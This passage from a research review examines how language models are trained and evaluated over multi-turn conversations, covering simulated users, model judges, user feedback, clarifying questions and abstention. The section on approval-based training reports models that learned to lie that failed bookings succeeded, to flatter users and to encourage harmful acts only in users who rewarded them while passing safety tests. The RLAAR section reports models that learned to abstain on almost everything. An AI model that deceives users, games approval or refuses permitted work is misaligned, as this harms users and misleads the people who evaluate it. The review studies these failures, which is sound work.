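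Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o solve 65 maths and programming tasks, ten times each, with different simulated users. It scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4 per cent with UserLM-8b. The paper attributes the drop to more realistic conversations, but UserLM-8b's less accurate descriptions of the tasks may explain part of it. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76 per cent of the information in the task, compared with 85 to 87 per cent for the two GPT models, and an assistant cannot reliably meet requirements that the user leaves out. It also often added requirements that were not in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions.

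*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports this doubt by comparing simulated users with real people. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulated users worked with the same agent on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. The study's realism index, from 0 to 100, averages six measures: four of behaviour, one of how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one of how closely the ratings match. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, GPT-4o scored 71.2 and UserLM-8b scored 62.0.

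The simulated users were too helpful and too polite. Among people's messages, 29 per cent were short and 15 per cent polite, compared with 1 and 49 per cent for GPT-4o. Simulated users also gave more details at once and complained less. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose models as users, up to 77.8 per cent. With the four models trained specifically to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, it completed fewer tasks than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions. A simulated user can therefore make a task harder without being more realistic. The τ-bench instructions are a poor fit for UserLM-8b, because they are detailed and it was built for vague goals. The people were paid to play customers and did not have real flights to change.

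Better prompts may not be enough to make simulated users behave like real ones. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in their study, some behaviours improved, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on the shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were and the hardest ones look harder, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score would not correct the error. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. All three studies used simulated users for testing. None trained an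 assistant with a more realistic simulated user and then tested it with people, so any benefit for training is still a guess.

### Verifiers and model judges

RLAAR, SCoRe and Xiong's multi-turn DPO take their scores from verifiers. Flattery is unlikely to raise a verifier's score, and for a maths problem the verifier measures what matters, the final answer. It doesn't measure how tiresome the conversation was, and for less clear-cut tasks it can also misjudge whether the task succeeded.

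In τ-bench, a program compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. The people who had played the customer considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33 per cent of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements are probably the customers' mistakes, since they couldn't see the database, and later audits found faults in the benchmark. But ratings of efficiency and general quality were also nearly the same whether the program had marked a conversation as a success or a failure, so training on this reward alone would do little to make the agent more pleasant to deal with.

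Model judges can score anything that can be described in words, which is why MTPO used one to score teaching quality and REFUEL used a reward model for general chat. These judges tend to score generously. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the τ-bench agent 1.11 points higher than people did for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, though slightly lower for completing the task. DPO and GRPO use only the differences between scores, so a judge that is equally generous to every reply does little harm in training, but one that ranks the worse reply first is dangerous.

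Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model plant errors of four kinds. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every account. A large and a small model then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's comment on the error. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real complaints from logged conversations. They then selected the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two versions without seeing the feedback. All figures are percentages.

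| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge prefers the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 | 54.6 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 | 34 |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 | 54 |

A model also judged whether each error had been fixed. It agreed well with human judges on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24), so the rows for planted errors are more reliable. Even so, the model judge missed nearly half of the corrections that Gemini 3 Flash could make only with help.

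Judges also seem to share the weaknesses of the models they judge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers, it chose the corrected version in 87.7 per cent of cases where it could fix the error unaided, but in 72.2 per cent of cases where it had needed feedback. A model that judges its own answers would therefore be least reliable on the mistakes that training most needs to correct. SWEET-RL partly avoids this problem by showing its critic the reference solution.

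### Learning from what users write next

Users in logged conversations can judge the replies they get, because they know what they wanted. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27 per cent of the messages repeated a request with some feedback on the last reply, and 1.25 per cent were praise.

Users' feedback messages are hard to use for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the requests behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than average, since some users praise a model for doing what it should have refused. Training on the content of complaints helped on the short questions of MT-Bench but not on the longer, more complex ones of WildBench. The researchers also had a strong model write new replies, either from scratch or using the user's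 complaint. A reward model scored the replies based on the complaint higher in only 19 per cent of cases, or 48 per cent when it was also shown the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such evaluations hide the value of feedback. The rise from 19 to 48 per cent supports them, although 48 per cent still shows no advantage for replies based on the complaint.

Another difficulty, which matters more when users specify a task over several turns, is that a follow-up message may add a requirement rather than correct a mistake. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The model that sorted their real user feedback classified only 47.9 per cent of it as applicable to everyone asking the same question. Treating the rest as corrections would teach the model being trained to apply one user's requirements to everyone,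 for example by making every pasta recipe vegan.

Jin and colleagues turn complaints into preference pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrites the unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message, a reward model discards rewrites that are no better than the originals, and DPO trains the model to prefer the remaining rewrites. The training also uses a summary of each user's tastes from earlier conversations. On held-out WildChat conversations, OpenAI's o3 compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, and the model's win rate rose from 32.5 per cent before training to 52.0 per cent after. Training on rewrites made without the old reply or the feedback already reached 46.3 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on users' feedback. Without filtering, the gain shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the original model in 72.6 per cent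 of comparisons.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced its replies in the logs with new ones from Llama. This weakens the link to real feedback, because the users' complaints were about the original replies.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither rewrites nor a reward model. Their method compares the probability of each token in a reply before and after the model sees what the user wrote next:

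A(token) = log [ π(token | history, next user message) / π(token | history) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. Suppose a user wants a plain yes or no, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05, that token gets an advantage of log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, and training makes it less likely. If the user instead changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so training hardly changes the model.

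The researchers trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7. Qwen3-4B gained more, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. Ordinary SFT on the same logs cut its win rate to 18.9, partly because older models had written many of the replies. These tests mostly use single requests, so they don't show whether the method helps a model through a long conversation. In the snowball problem, the method would penalise the earlier answer of 3 hours once the melting came up, although that answer was right given what the user had said. The model might learn to hold back or to assume details that nobody has mentioned.

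*WildReward* (2026) uses the same kind of feedback to train a reward model, which can then score new replies that no user has seen.

### When the score is approval

A thumbs-up is easier to collect and quantify than a written complaint, but it measures whether the user liked the reply, not whether the reply was true or good for the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a model trains on such ratings. Llama 3 8B Instruct talked to simulated users in four settings, including therapy-like chats and travel bookings. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the model with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

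Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

The researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2 per cent of users rewarding such replies, since it may seem unrealistic that every user would. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and excessive agreement showed no difference between this model and the original.

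Two remedies worked only in part. Adding safety data, even as three quarters of the training mix, improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking. All the users in the study were simulated, and their instructions made harmful replies earn reward. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns; with up to ten, training became too unstable to increase the harm. The study shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often it would do so in a real product.

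A real case followed five months later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

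OpenAI's usual checks missed the model's excessive agreement. Automatic test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for this and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It then announced that it would test for excessive agreement before each release and that behaviour problems could block a launch even when user ratings were good.

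Meta tried a more controlled version of the same idea. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart from the user. They added this reward, at different weights, to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each resulting 70-billion-parameter model with real users on at least a million prompts.

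| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so even the gain of 28 per cent means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Users often give one at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. As a result, the model with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly, sometimes when the user had only typed something unclear. Both models trained for hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question. Many of those questions were probably offers of further help, but the count doesn't separate them from questions about missing details.

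## Training models to ask or to wait when information is missing

Many failures in sharded conversations begin when the model guesses at missing facts and the guess stays in the history as those facts arrive. If such guesses cause errors in later replies, it makes sense to train the model not to guess.

Laban and colleagues found that models scored higher in conversations where they first attempted an answer late. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on sharded maths problems. Both findings are correlations. Wang's team also found that after ordinary RL with a reward for correct answers to complete problems, their models were more likely to guess an answer directly when a problem was incomplete.

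A model that lacks a fact can ask for it or abstain, which means declining to answer yet. Asking usually helps the user more, but it is harder to train because someone has to respond to the question. To teach abstention, a script only has to reveal the next fact.

### What a question is worth

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

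V = (expected quality of the best reply after the user's answer) − (expected quality of the best reply now)

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing how long Jay needs for his snowballs, and an 80 per cent chance once it knows how fast he works. Asking how fast he works is then worth 0.7. A question about his sister has no value, because no answer would change the reply. Each question also takes up the user's time, so one with a small positive value may still not be worth asking.

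The model can't calculate this value directly because it doesn't know what the user will say. Without training, models estimate it badly. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the task was to work out what a speaker was referring to. An untrained model asked a question in 51.9 per cent of the cases that needed none, and didn't ask in 73.9 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2 per cent, slightly below the 79.2 per cent it reached when it never asked. Better prompts may not solve this. Li, Wu and Meng found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing fact.

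### Judging a question by the answer that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual preference data are partly to blame. Raters who see only the next reply may prefer a complete answer to a question, even if the answer rests on an assumption. The researchers therefore let the conversation run for one more exchange before labelling the replies:

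1. Take a factual question with several acceptable answers, depending on what the person meant. Each answer stands for a different simulated user.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Let each simulated user respond to each clarifying question, and have a model give a final answer to each response.
4. Score each of the seven candidates by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.
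5. Train the model with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring candidates.

Suppose two people ask how long a football match lasts, and one means soccer while the other means American football. The direct answer "90 minutes" satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy both and score 1. Asking whether they mean a men's or a women's match doesn't reveal which sport they mean, so it doesn't improve the score. If both had meant soccer, the direct answer would also have scored 1, and it would have been preferred because ties go to the direct answer.

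The table shows results on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people marked questions as ambiguous or not. The F1 score, out of 100, measures how well the model's answers match the ones the users wanted.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly, SFT | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks first, SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
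| … then DPO, labels from a reward model that sees only the question | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| … then DPO, labels from the simulated outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, SFT | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| … then DPO, labels from the simulated outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The two DPO-trained versions that always ask were trained on the same candidate questions and differ only in the labels, so the gain of about 4 to 6 points is good evidence for judging a question by its outcome.

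The advantage of asking over answering directly is less certain. Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions. In the test, GPT-4 played the user and had the right answer in its prompt. The researchers discarded responses that contained the answer, but hints could remain. Real users who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer, so they can't give such hints.

Learning when to ask was harder than learning what to ask. When Llama 2 could choose, it asked about 56 per cent of the time, but its choices matched the human labels for ambiguity in only 53.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choice at the same rate. It was somewhat better at identifying when its direct answer would be correct and sufficient (61.9 per cent, compared with 55.4 for random choice). The method allows only one question, and all the answers are a few words long.

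### CollabLLM: looking further ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend this approach to longer conversations and to tasks such as writing and programming. They score a whole conversation as

R = task score − min(λ · number of tokens, 1) + interactivity score

The task score might be 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The middle term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the penalty per token. A language model judges how engaging the assistant was on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for a single reply is the average of R over simulated continuations of the conversation. The researchers ran three continuations of up to two turns for each reply, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. REFUEL also rates replies by what follows them, but it continues each conversation to the end.

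In one example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains a full program that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user never asked for. The other asks about the user's requirements first. A judge given only the replies rates the program higher. Both replies score 0 on a correctness test, because the program is wrong and the question contains no program. With two turns of look-ahead, the question scores clearly higher, because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

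Wu and colleagues used the reward to train Llama 3.1 8B in four ways. They first had GPT-4o write several replies at each turn, ranked them by the reward and continued from the best one, producing 500 conversations for each task. They trained one version of the model on the best replies with SFT and another on pairs of better and worse replies with DPO. They then trained the SFT version further with PPO and the DPO version with more DPO, this time computing rewards for the model's own replies.

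| Llama 3.1 8B | Documents: similarity to target text (BLEU) | Code: programs passing (%) | Maths: correct (%) | Maths: tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 3,400 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 2,900 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 2,880 |
| SFT, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 2,590 |
| DPO on prepared data | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 2,400 |
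| … then DPO on its own replies | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 2,370 |

Supervised fine-tuning barely improved on a good prompt, and training on the model's own replies usually helped. The paper's headline gain of 18.5 per cent is the average relative improvement of the last version over the prompted model; the absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. The 4-point gain in maths is 8 problems out of 200, which could be chance. Interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but the training had rewarded interactivity directly.

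The test with people is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 per cent. The prompted model took longer than either of the others, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions. Some CollabLLM users also had to repeat information they had already given. But questions can help people decide what they want to write, whereas a sharded maths problem has a fixed answer. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found no improvement from CollabLLM on sharded tasks.

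CollabLLM also asked too often. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3 per cent for the original model. But it also did so on 27.7 per cent of the clear questions, up from 9.6 per cent.

Later methods train models to ask more useful questions. M R and colleagues start with a detailed description of an image, hide some of the details and have the model ask a simulated user about them. The reward is the share of hidden details that the model recovers. Some simulated users run out of patience, so the model has to ask its most useful questions first. In a preregistered study with 76 people, the trained model produced images significantly closer to the ones participants were trying to match, with fewer questions and in less time. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards each question separately,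 combining the information it brings out with an estimate of how the conversation will go from there. The model receives a penalty for questions that bring out nothing new.

SFT can be better than RL at teaching a model when to stop asking questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a model trained with SFT stopped after the right number of questions in 89.1 per cent of cases that needed two and 66.7 per cent of those that needed three. With the RL method ArCHer, the figures were 64.7 and 34.2 per cent.

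### RLAAR: rewarding the model for waiting

Li and colleagues designed RLAAR for conversations in which the user reveals facts without being asked. The model trains on the solvable conversations described earlier, where it earns a reward for a correct final answer, and on unsolvable ones, where the script stops before all the shards have arrived. In an unsolvable conversation, the last reply scores 1 if it contains the word "Abstain" and 0 otherwise.

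An unsolvable conversation that stops after two shards looks exactly like a longer, solvable one after its second shard. A model that learns to abstain in the unsolvable conversation will therefore also tend to wait in the middle of the solvable one, even though nothing directly rewards it for waiting there. Waiting keeps the model's guesses out of the conversation history.

In one conversation from the paper, the user asks how many vines Steve needs for his cherry tomatoes. The untrained model assumes that he wants ten plants and answers 10. Two messages later it changes its answer to 4, and it ends on 10 again, although the correct answer is 21. The model trained with RLAAR lists the missing facts and abstains until the last message, then answers correctly. Its list would help a real user, but a reply of just "Abstain" would earn the same reward.

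By default, 10 per cent of the multi-turn training conversations are unsolvable. These unsolvable conversations enter the curriculum at the two-shard stage, and the model moves on to more shards once its reward reaches 80 per cent of its initial level. Training uses only maths and code problems, 1,000 of each. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-8B before and after training. "One message" means all the shards arrive together.

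| Task | One message, before | One message, after | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | Correct abstention, before | Correct abstention, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 88.4 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 39.1 | 80.8 |
| Code | 60.0 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 44.8 | 28.9 | 72.3 |
| Database | 76.0 | 77.6 | 46.1 | 63.2 | 31.1 | 69.7 |
| Actions | 99.0 | 97.4 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 34.7 | 69.7 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the ratio of sharded to one-message accuracy rose from 62.6 to 75.1 per cent, and correct abstention in unsolvable conversations rose from 33.5 to 73.4 per cent. The training also improved performance on Database, a kind of task it didn't include, but performance on Actions hardly improved.

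Models can decline to answer in many ways, so the test used GPT-4o to label whether each reply was an abstention. On 100 maths examples, its labels matched human labels 92 per cent of the time for an untrained model and 97 per cent for a trained one.

### When a better ratio is not a better model

The ratio of sharded to one-message accuracy can rise because a model improves in sharded conversations or because it gets worse when everything arrives in one message. Qwen3-8B improved in sharded conversations, where its accuracy rose from 50.6 to 60.6 per cent, while its average one-message accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent.

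The smaller Qwen3-1.7B shows the problem on Database. Its sharded accuracy rose only from 38.8 to 41.1 per cent, and its one-message accuracy fell from 51.1 to 47.7. The ratio of sharded to one-message accuracy rose from 76 to 86 per cent, but more than half of that rise came from the drop in one-message accuracy. (The paper gives the second ratio as 92.5, which doesn't match its own accuracy figures.) The ratio can also stay almost the same when accuracy falls in both settings, as it did for an SFT version of Qwen3-8B.

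### How much waiting is too much

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with different shares of unsolvable conversations. Both scores in the table are percentages.

| Share of unsolvable conversations in training | Sharded accuracy relative to one message | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| No RL training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
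| 40% | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Including a small share of unsolvable conversations in training improves both abstention and performance on the sharded tasks, compared with training on correct answers alone. Above 20 per cent, the model continues to abstain more often but solves fewer of the tasks. According to the paper, abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so the model ends up abstaining on almost everything.

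A simple calculation shows why always abstaining can give a higher reward than always answering. Let m be the share of unsolvable conversations and p the model's chance of solving a solvable one. If the model couldn't tell the two kinds apart, it would receive an average reward of (1 − m) · p by always answering and m by always abstaining. With p = 0.4 and m = 0.1, answering gives 0.36 and abstaining gives 0.1. When m rises to 0.5, answering gives 0.2 and abstaining gives 0.5. The rewards are equal at m = p/(1 + p), or about 0.29. A real model can partly tell the two kinds apart, but the less it can, the more it gains from a blanket policy. The formula also suggests that for a weaker model, a smaller share of unsolvable conversations is enough to make always abstaining the better policy.

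The abstention score doesn't measure this failure, because it covers only unsolvable conversations. A model that never answered anything would score 100. Li and colleagues don't report how often their models abstain after receiving every fact, so the falling accuracy is the only sign of this failure.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, found a similar trade-off with single messages. They removed or altered a necessary fact in some of the training problems and rewarded five kinds of reply to them:

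| Reply to an incomplete problem | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Gives a formula with the missing fact as a variable | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Answers with an invented fact and doesn't mention it | −1.0 |

Raising the share of incomplete problems from 10 to 50 per cent improved the average score on such problems from 28.3 to 53.2, but accuracy on complete school maths problems fell from 92.5 to 82.1 per cent. The researchers chose 30 per cent. Declining to answer appeared early in training, while questions and formulas became common more slowly, which supports the view that abstention is the easiest of these behaviours to learn.

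A formula can be a good compromise when the user is going to add facts later. In the snowball problem, the model could reply that the hours Jay needs equal 60 divided by his net gain per hour, which is the number of snowballs he makes minus the number that melt. This answer is useful and stays correct when the user supplies the details. Tong and colleagues tested only single replies, so they did not check whether such answers help later in a conversation.

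*ICPO* also trains models on single replies, but tests them on whole conversations. Wang and colleagues removed one or two facts from some of the training problems and gave full reward to any reply that asked, hedged or declined. Accuracy on sharded maths problems was 35.4 per cent for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, 47.2 after ordinary RL and 55.4 after ICPO. The paper's headline gain of 75 per cent is relative to untrained models. Relative to ordinary RL, the gain is about 17 per cent for this model and 26 per cent for a smaller one. A general method for keeping a model's replies varied during RL reached 51.6 per cent without training on incomplete problems, so part of the improvement may not come from learning to wait.

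### When the user gets a detail wrong

Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that waiting treats a symptom and can't work at all in one common situation. Suppose the user states the whole snowball problem but says that Jay makes 30 snowballs an hour. The model correctly works out that he needs about 2.7 hours, and the user then writes that the rate is actually 20. Nothing was missing from the first message, so the model had no reason to ask or wait. It now has to abandon an answer that was right for the original rate, and a habit of waiting doesn't help it do that. Training a model to wait may even give it less practice at abandoning answers, because fewer of its training histories contain one that it has to abandon.

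This is a sound objection to relying on waiting alone, but Chen and colleagues did not run RLAAR or CollabLLM on conversations with corrections. They also acknowledge that abstention can work when facts arrive one at a time. Such conversations are common. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, describes real requests as often underspecified, and M R and colleagues say the same of requests for images.

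The two approaches can also work together. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method that targets its tendency to stick to earlier answers and doesn't reward waiting. On sharded tasks, the model kept 74.4 per cent of its one-message performance. When they added an instruction to abstain if information was missing, this rose to 77.3 per cent, slightly above the 76.4 per cent for RLAAR.

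## Where the errors come from: earlier replies, unclear intent or fading attention

Teaching a model to wait keeps its guesses out of the conversation history, but doesn't change how it handles a bad guess already there. Researchers disagree about why such a history lowers performance. Most recent work attributes the drop to the model's own earlier replies, one group attributes it to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, and an older line of work attributes it to attention that fades as the conversation grows. A training method aimed at the wrong cause may improve scores on one benchmark and little else.

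### Contextual inertia

Chen and colleagues use the term *contextual inertia* for a model's tendency to keep to its earlier reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was right. In one of their examples, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and gives the details over several messages. Before the user gives the price, the model supposes that insurance might cover 80 per cent. The user then writes that an hour costs $125. John had 24 hours of therapy, so the correct answer is $3,000, but the model subtracts the supposed insurance payment and answers $600.

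To test how general this is, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the reasoning in each final reply resembled that in the reply before it. Most final replies strongly resembled the previous one, and the ratings were distributed almost identically whether the final answer was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that models hold on to their earlier reasoning indiscriminately. The pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater, and also appeared in newer models, including o3.

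The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. A reply counts as strongly similar if it keeps the same reasoning and only changes the numbers, which is what a good reply does when the user corrects a rate. Sorting conversations by outcome causes another problem. Suppose a model abandons half of its bad answers and then solves those problems. Those conversations join the group with right answers and lower its average similarity, while the group with wrong answers keeps the cases in which the model kept its bad answer. The two groups could then look alike even though the model often detects a bad history.

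The better-known figure comes from a second analysis. GPT-4o read conversations that had ended in a wrong answer and assigned each to one of three causes:

- The earlier replies seemed correct but misled the model when new information arrived.
- The earlier replies were wrong, and the final reply repeated the error.
- The earlier replies were generally good, and the model made a new mistake in the final reply.

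The first two causes together accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the errors, and for more than 70 per cent in o3 and GPT-5-mini.

Chen and colleagues included only problems that the model solved more than 70 per cent of the time when it received all the information in one message. This sensibly excludes problems that are too hard even in a single message, but it means that the figure is not a share of all errors. The figure also depends on GPT-4o's reading of the transcripts. A judge that finds similar mistakes in an early reply and at the end will tend to connect them, although the model might have made the second mistake without the first.

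Repeated attempts provide some indirect support. With one attempt per problem, the share of problems solved fell by more than 20 per cent on average when the facts arrived one at a time, and by about 10 per cent when the user corrected wrong facts. When the models had eight attempts and a problem counted as solved if any of them succeeded, the share fell by less than 7 per cent and about 2 per cent respectively. As in the test by Laban and colleagues, the models could still solve most of the problems but did so less reliably. This fits the idea that the history leads them to a bad answer, but it doesn't show which part of the history is responsible.

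### Self-anchored drift

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, describe much the same fault from another angle. They start from a standard that a reliable model should meet:

π(y | h) ≈ π(y | c)

Here c is the full prompt, h is the sharded conversation after the user has supplied every fact, and y is the final answer. Both c and h contain the same facts, so the model should give any particular answer about the same probability in either case. They use the term *self-anchored drift* for cases where assumptions in the model's earlier replies pull the final answer away from this standard.

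One of their measurements concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model distributes weights over the tokens before it, and the weights add up to 1. This happens many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Lin and colleagues mark the tokens in which the user states relevant facts and those in which the model commits itself to a guess or a premature answer. Their ratio is

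log (average attention to a token of the user's facts / average attention to a token of the model's commitments)

averaged over the tokens of the final answer and the attention heads. If a token of the user's facts receives an average weight of 0.004 and a token of a guess receives 0.001, the ratio is log 4 = 1.39. For Qwen3-8B on sharded maths problems, before any further training, it was 1.45. So the model already gave the user's facts about four times as much attention per token as its own guesses, and still often went wrong. Lin and colleagues call the ratio descriptive and don't treat it as an explanation. It also can't separate a preference for relevant facts from a preference for the user's messages, because in these conversations the user supplies all the facts.

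Editing the history gives stronger evidence. In 537 conversations that contained a wrong early answer, the researchers compared the probability the model gave that answer with the probability it gave the right one. In 324 of them, the wrong answer was at least as probable. Hiding the model's earlier commitments in these conversations multiplied the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 2.4, averaged per token. In the other 213, where the right answer was already more probable, hiding them made almost no difference.

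In another experiment, Lin and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with neutral phrases such as "Message received", repeated to match the reply's length in tokens. They kept the user's messages and had the model write a new final answer. They also tried two prompts that change how the model replies but not the history. The table shows the results for the untrained Qwen3-8B on 103 maths problems.

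| What the model receives | Correct (%) | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 90.2 | – |
| All shards in one message | 87.4 | – |
| Sharded conversation | 65.9 | 1.45 |
| … with an instruction to check for missing facts before each reply | 67.0 | 1.64 |
| … with an instruction to restate the goal before each reply | 72.8 | 1.83 |
| … with neutral text in place of its earlier replies | 80.6 | – |

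Replacing the model's replies with neutral ones of the same length recovered 14.7 of the 24.3 points that the model loses in a sharded conversation, so the content of the replies must account for most of the loss here. But the neutral version still scores 6.8 points lower than the same shards sent in one message, so receiving the facts over several turns seems to do some harm in itself.

A planted mistake can lower accuracy even more. The researchers gave the model a complete problem, followed by a reply, presented as the model's own, that said the calculation had been checked but gave a wrong number, usually the right answer plus one. When the user then asked for the final answer, accuracy fell from 90.2 to 33.0 per cent. This is an extreme case, because the user is almost asking the model to repeat the number it has supposedly just checked. In a separate test, the user's own message contained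 the wrong number as a "verified" hint, and accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent. The two tests differ in wording and layout, so they don't show that the model relies more on its own replies than on the user's messages.

### Replaying conversations without the earlier replies

Lin and colleagues ran the neutral-reply test on one model and one kind of task. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Jinnan Li and colleagues ran a similar test on five models and all six task families. They took finished sharded conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote a new final reply, and the benchmark's program scored it.

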